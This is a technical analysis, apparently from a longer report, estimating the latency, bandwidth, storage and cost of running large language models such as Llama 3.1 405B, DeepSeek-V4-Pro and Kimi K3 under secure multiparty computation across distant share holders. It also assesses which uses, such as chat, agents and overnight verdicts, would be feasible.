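| Model | Weights (billions) | Layers | Shuffled values (minutes) | FSS (minutes) | Share conversion (minutes) |
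|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 32 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 80 | 2.7 | 13 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 126 | 4.2 | 20 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 61 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 93 | 3.1 | 15 | 81 |

By this formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would wait less than Llama 3.1 70B, although it has 23 times as many weights.

In practice, DeepSeek's advantage would probably disappear. The model carries several parallel versions of its intermediate values from layer to layer and mixes them with a small matrix that it recalculates for each token. To keep this matrix stable, it rescales the columns and then the rows, repeating the pair 20 times. Each rescaling is a division that can't start until the previous one finishes. At the seven rounds per division counted earlier, the 40 divisions take 280 rounds, while the entire simple layer in that count took 114.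 The holders could do these divisions alongside the layer's other work, but the layer would still take more than twice as long. This step takes almost no time on a graphics card, so DeepSeek had no reason to avoid it.

Kimi K3's design may instead reduce the number of rounds. In 69 of its 93 layers, attention uses a running summary of the text, which the model updates mostly by multiplication. These layers avoid the softmax over earlier tokens, which accounted for two-thirds of the rounds in the simple layer.

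An owner could also train a model with few, very wide layers for this purpose. But even with only one round trip per token, a model that generated tokens one at a time could produce at most four a second at a round-trip time of 250 ms, or 14 at 70 ms. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives the speed of Moonshot's own service as 62 tokens a second, or one every 16 ms. A signal can travel through 1,600 km of fibre and back in 16 ms, so holders farther apart than that could not match the service even with one round trip per token.

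### How many conversations batching needs

Batching can raise total output, though each conversation stays slow. The number of conversations that must run at once is the total tokens per second multiplied by the seconds each token takes. The table shows this number for Llama 3.1 405B at a total of 1,000 tokens a second.

| Method | Conversations at 70 ms | Conversations at 250 ms | Memory per holder at 250 ms |
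|---|---|---|---|
| One round trip per token | 70 | 250 | 1 TB |
| Shuffled values | 71,000 | 252,000 | 1,000 TB |
| FSS | 335,000 | 1.2 million | 4,900 TB |
| Share conversion | 1.9 million | 6.6 million | 27,000 TB |

At 62 tokens a second each, 16 ordinary conversations would produce the same output.

The memory holds the conversations' KV caches. Llama 3.1 405B has eight sets of keys and values in each of its 126 layers, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives 128 numbers for each key or value. Each token therefore needs 2 × 8 × 128 × 126, or about 258,000, numbers. An ordinary service stores each number in two bytes. A share holder would need about 16 bytes, because it keeps the masked number and its share of the mask, each as a 64-bit value. A 1,000-token conversation would take up 4.1 GB at each holder.

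Each holder would need about 340,000 H100s to keep 27,000 TB in GPU memory. Disks would be far cheaper and probably fast enough, because each conversation spends nearly all its time waiting. The model reads a conversation's whole cache once per token, so the disks would need to deliver about 4 TB a second. Huang and colleagues consider 10 GB a second realistic for a server with several fast drives, so about 400 of these servers would be enough. Newer models need less storage. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's at a context of a million tokens.

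Storage is therefore expensive but possible. It would be harder to find 6.6 million conversations whose users would accept one token every two hours.

### How much data each token needs

Batching has a second limit, because each conversation adds its own data.

In PUMA's tests on LLaMA-7B, a four-token prompt required 0.91 GB of communication and an eight-token prompt 1.79 GB, so each extra token added about 0.22 GB, or 7 MB per layer. Most of the data in a layer comes from nonlinear operations, so that data should grow with the number of activations. Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 activations per layer, compared with 11,008 for LLaMA-7B, so the estimate rises to 34 MB per layer, or about 4 GB per token across all layers.

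Zheng and colleagues measured more traffic, 33 MB for a PUMA layer with 16,384 activations. Their separate test of the GELU function found about 1.7 kilobytes per number, which accounts for 28 MB of that total. Scaling up in the same way gives 14 GB per token. The two results differ by a factor of about three, possibly because one team counted a single server's traffic and the other counted all three servers'. Huang and colleagues' BERT-Base figures, from different software, give 5 GB.

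The other methods can be scaled similarly, using Zheng and colleagues' 0.49 MB per layer for shuffled values and Ma and colleagues' measurements for FSS. All figures apply only if the holders exchange the masked weights once and keep them. Otherwise each holder would send another 3.2 TB for every token.

| Method | Data per token (GB) | Sending time at 120 megabits per second | Sending time at 10 gigabits per second | Transfer charge per token |
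|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | 0.25 | 17 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 cents |
| FSS, online | 2 | 2.2 minutes | 1.6 seconds | 4 cents |
| FSS, keys | 26 | 29 minutes | 21 seconds | 52 cents |
| Share conversion | 4–14 | 4–16 minutes | 3–11 seconds | 8–28 cents |

Seo and colleagues measured the slower speed between Seoul and Stockholm. For a single conversation, sending the data takes much less time than waiting, except when FSS is used on the slower link. FSS keys are meant to cut the waiting to 20 minutes, but delivering them over that link would take longer than that.

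For a large batch, the amount of data becomes the main obstacle. At 1,000 tokens a second, enough to serve the equivalent of 16 ordinary users, share conversion would need 32 to 112 terabits per second. Google's Dunant cable between the United States and France, one of the larger transatlantic cables, can carry about 250 terabits per second.

The charges in the table use the Amazon price that Huang and colleagues assume, 2 cents per GB. Transmitting a million tokens would cost $5,000 with shuffled values and $80,000 to $280,000 with share conversion. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of Kimi K3's output, a price that includes all the computing. Governments could lease their own fibre instead of paying cloud prices, but to transmit a million tokens for $15, they would need to pay about a 300th of Amazon's price per GB with shuffled values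 and less than a 5,000th with share conversion.

Reading a prompt takes as much data per token as generating an answer. A longer prompt adds little delay from distance, but reading 1,000 tokens with share conversion requires sending 4 to 14 TB, which takes one to three hours at 10 gigabits per second.

### Choosing experts in secret

In a mixture-of-experts model, the holders also have to hide which experts each token uses. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 chooses them. The model uses a small matrix to score each of a layer's 896 experts, then adds a fixed correction to each score. It picks the 16 experts with the highest corrected scores and combines their outputs. Every token also goes through two shared experts.

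If the holders could see which 16 experts the model chose, they could run only those. But there are more than 10³³ ways to pick 16 experts from 896, and the model picks a new set in each of 92 layers, so the holders could learn a lot about the text from the pattern. A holder that can submit its own prompts could record which patterns match which words, even without reading any weights. The risk is more direct in DeepSeek-V4, where the first three layers choose experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's number in the vocabulary. Anyone who knows the formula can list the few tokens that would lead to a given choice of experts.

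Finding the 16 highest scores in secret takes either many rounds or a lot of data. A standard sorting network for this many scores has 55 stages, or about 500 rounds at nine rounds per stage. The holders could instead compare all pairs of scores at once, then count how many other scores each one exceeds. This takes only two comparisons in sequence, or about 16 rounds. But each layer has 400,960 pairs, and VeilTune needs 432 bytes per comparison, so each holder would send 16 GB per token across all 92 layers, or about 3 GB if it first shortened the scores to 16 bits. Comparing all pairs is still faster on a long link. At one gigabit per second, 16 GB takes about two minutes to send, while 500 extra round trips per layer would take more than three hours at 250 ms each.

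The holders must then use the chosen experts without learning which they are. The simplest way is to run all 896 and multiply the unwanted results by a secret zero. This adds hardly any rounds, but each token then uses all 2.8 trillion weights instead of 104 billion, which takes 27 times as much arithmetic. The number of activations also rises 50-fold. If each activation needs as much data as in PUMA, traffic would rise from 3–10 GB per token to 160–510 GB.

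A less wasteful method would compute the matrix products for every expert but apply the activation function only for the chosen 16. After the first products, the holders would select the chosen experts' results by multiplying by secret zeros and ones. They would apply the activation function to those results, then return the outputs to their original positions, with zeros everywhere else, for the final product. By a rough count, this adds 12 GB per token and a few rounds per layer. It saves most of the traffic but none of the arithmetic. Either method would lose the advantage that makes mixture-of-experts models attractive, which is using only a small part of the weights for each token.

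### Long texts and long reasoning

Longer texts add some waiting and much more data. Finding the largest attention score takes seven stages of comparisons for 128 tokens and 17 for 131,072, about the longest text Llama 3.1 accepts. Huang and colleagues attribute less than 20% of the overhead for a single input to this step, which works out to at most six round trips per stage. Ten more stages would therefore raise the count for share conversion from 210 round trips per layer to at most 270.

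The data grows much faster as the text gets longer. For each new token, every one of Llama's 128 attention heads computes a score for every earlier token. A layer has as many scores as activations at 416 tokens of text, and 315 times as many at 131,072. Each score probably needs less data than an activation. Huang and colleagues found that in BERT-Base, without the search for a maximum, attention added little to the total for texts of up to 512 tokens. If a score takes a tenth as much data as an activation, the scores for each new token at the end of a 131,072-token text would still add 130 to 440 GB.

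Recent models avoid much of this work, but some of their methods create new problems under MPC. In about half of its layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses each group of four tokens into one entry and attends only to the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. With a million tokens of text, the holders would have to pick those from 250,000 candidates without seeing them. Comparing every pair, as with the experts, would take 31 billion comparisons per layer, so they would have to select in stages, which adds rounds. Kimi K3's running summaries avoid this selection in three-quarters of its layers.

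Reasoning is a bigger problem for waiting time, because the model generates its reasoning one token at a time before it answers. According to Moonshot's documentation, Kimi K3 always reasons before answering. If it generated 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait three weeks at 250 ms with shuffled values, more than three months with FSS and a year and a half with share conversion. DeepSeek-V4 has a built-in module that drafts one extra token per run, which could at best halve such times. A separate draft model could do somewhat better on predictable text.

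All these figures also assume semi-honest holders. If protection against cheating increased online time by the same proportion as in the 2019 three-continent test, 20 minutes per token would become 36. That test is weak evidence about transformers, but governments that distrust each other would probably insist on such protection.

### What each use would require

Whether these delays matter depends on how many tokens the model must generate one after another before a deadline. People read about four words a second, or roughly five tokens, so a chatbot should write at least that fast. The other rows in this table are examples: an agent that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, code and commands in an eight-hour day, and two overnight jobs that must finish within 12 hours.

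| Use | Time available per token | Round trips available at 70 ms | Round trips available at 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.2 seconds | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent, 100,000 tokens in a day | 0.29 seconds | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Overnight report, 500 tokens | 86 seconds | 1,234 | 346 |
| Overnight verdict, one token | 12 hours | 617,000 | 173,000 |

Llama 3.1 405B needs between 1,008 and 26,460 round trips per token.

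**Chat** would be several hundred times too slow even with shuffled values at 70 ms, and no plausible saving in rounds per layer would close that gap. It would need either a much shorter link or FHE on far faster computers. Counting only the time light spends in fibre, the holders could be up to 20 km apart with shuffled values, 4 km with FSS and less than 1 km with share conversion. The FHE version of GPT-2 small described earlier was about 2,700 times too slow for chat, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many weights.

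**Agents** take almost the same time per token as chat, so they need the same improvements. Running many agents in parallel would raise the total output, but when an agent fixes a program, each step depends on the result of the previous test. Such an agent could work at a distance only if its tasks were short or its owner were willing to wait months.

**Overnight reports** are feasible on shorter intercontinental routes. At 70 ms, shuffled values would produce 500 tokens in just under ten hours. FSS would take 47 hours, but drafts that yielded four tokens per run would cut that to about 12, if checking a draft took no longer than generating a single token. At 250 ms, FSS would need 14 tokens per run to finish overnight, which is more than draft models usually achieve. With a shallower model of 30 ordinary layers, it would need only about three. For a 500-token report from the full-size model,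 the dealer would have to deliver at least 13 TB of keys in advance.

**Single verdicts**, such as whether a document describes a weapon, are feasible overnight with every method, even at 250 ms. With share conversion, the holders would wait 1.8 hours for the answer and could spend the remaining ten hours sending data. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, they could process 3 to 11 documents of 1,000 tokens each per night. Shuffled values would allow about 200, and FSS about 25 if the keys arrived beforehand. Here, sending less data and using links with more capacity would help far more than shortening the round trip.
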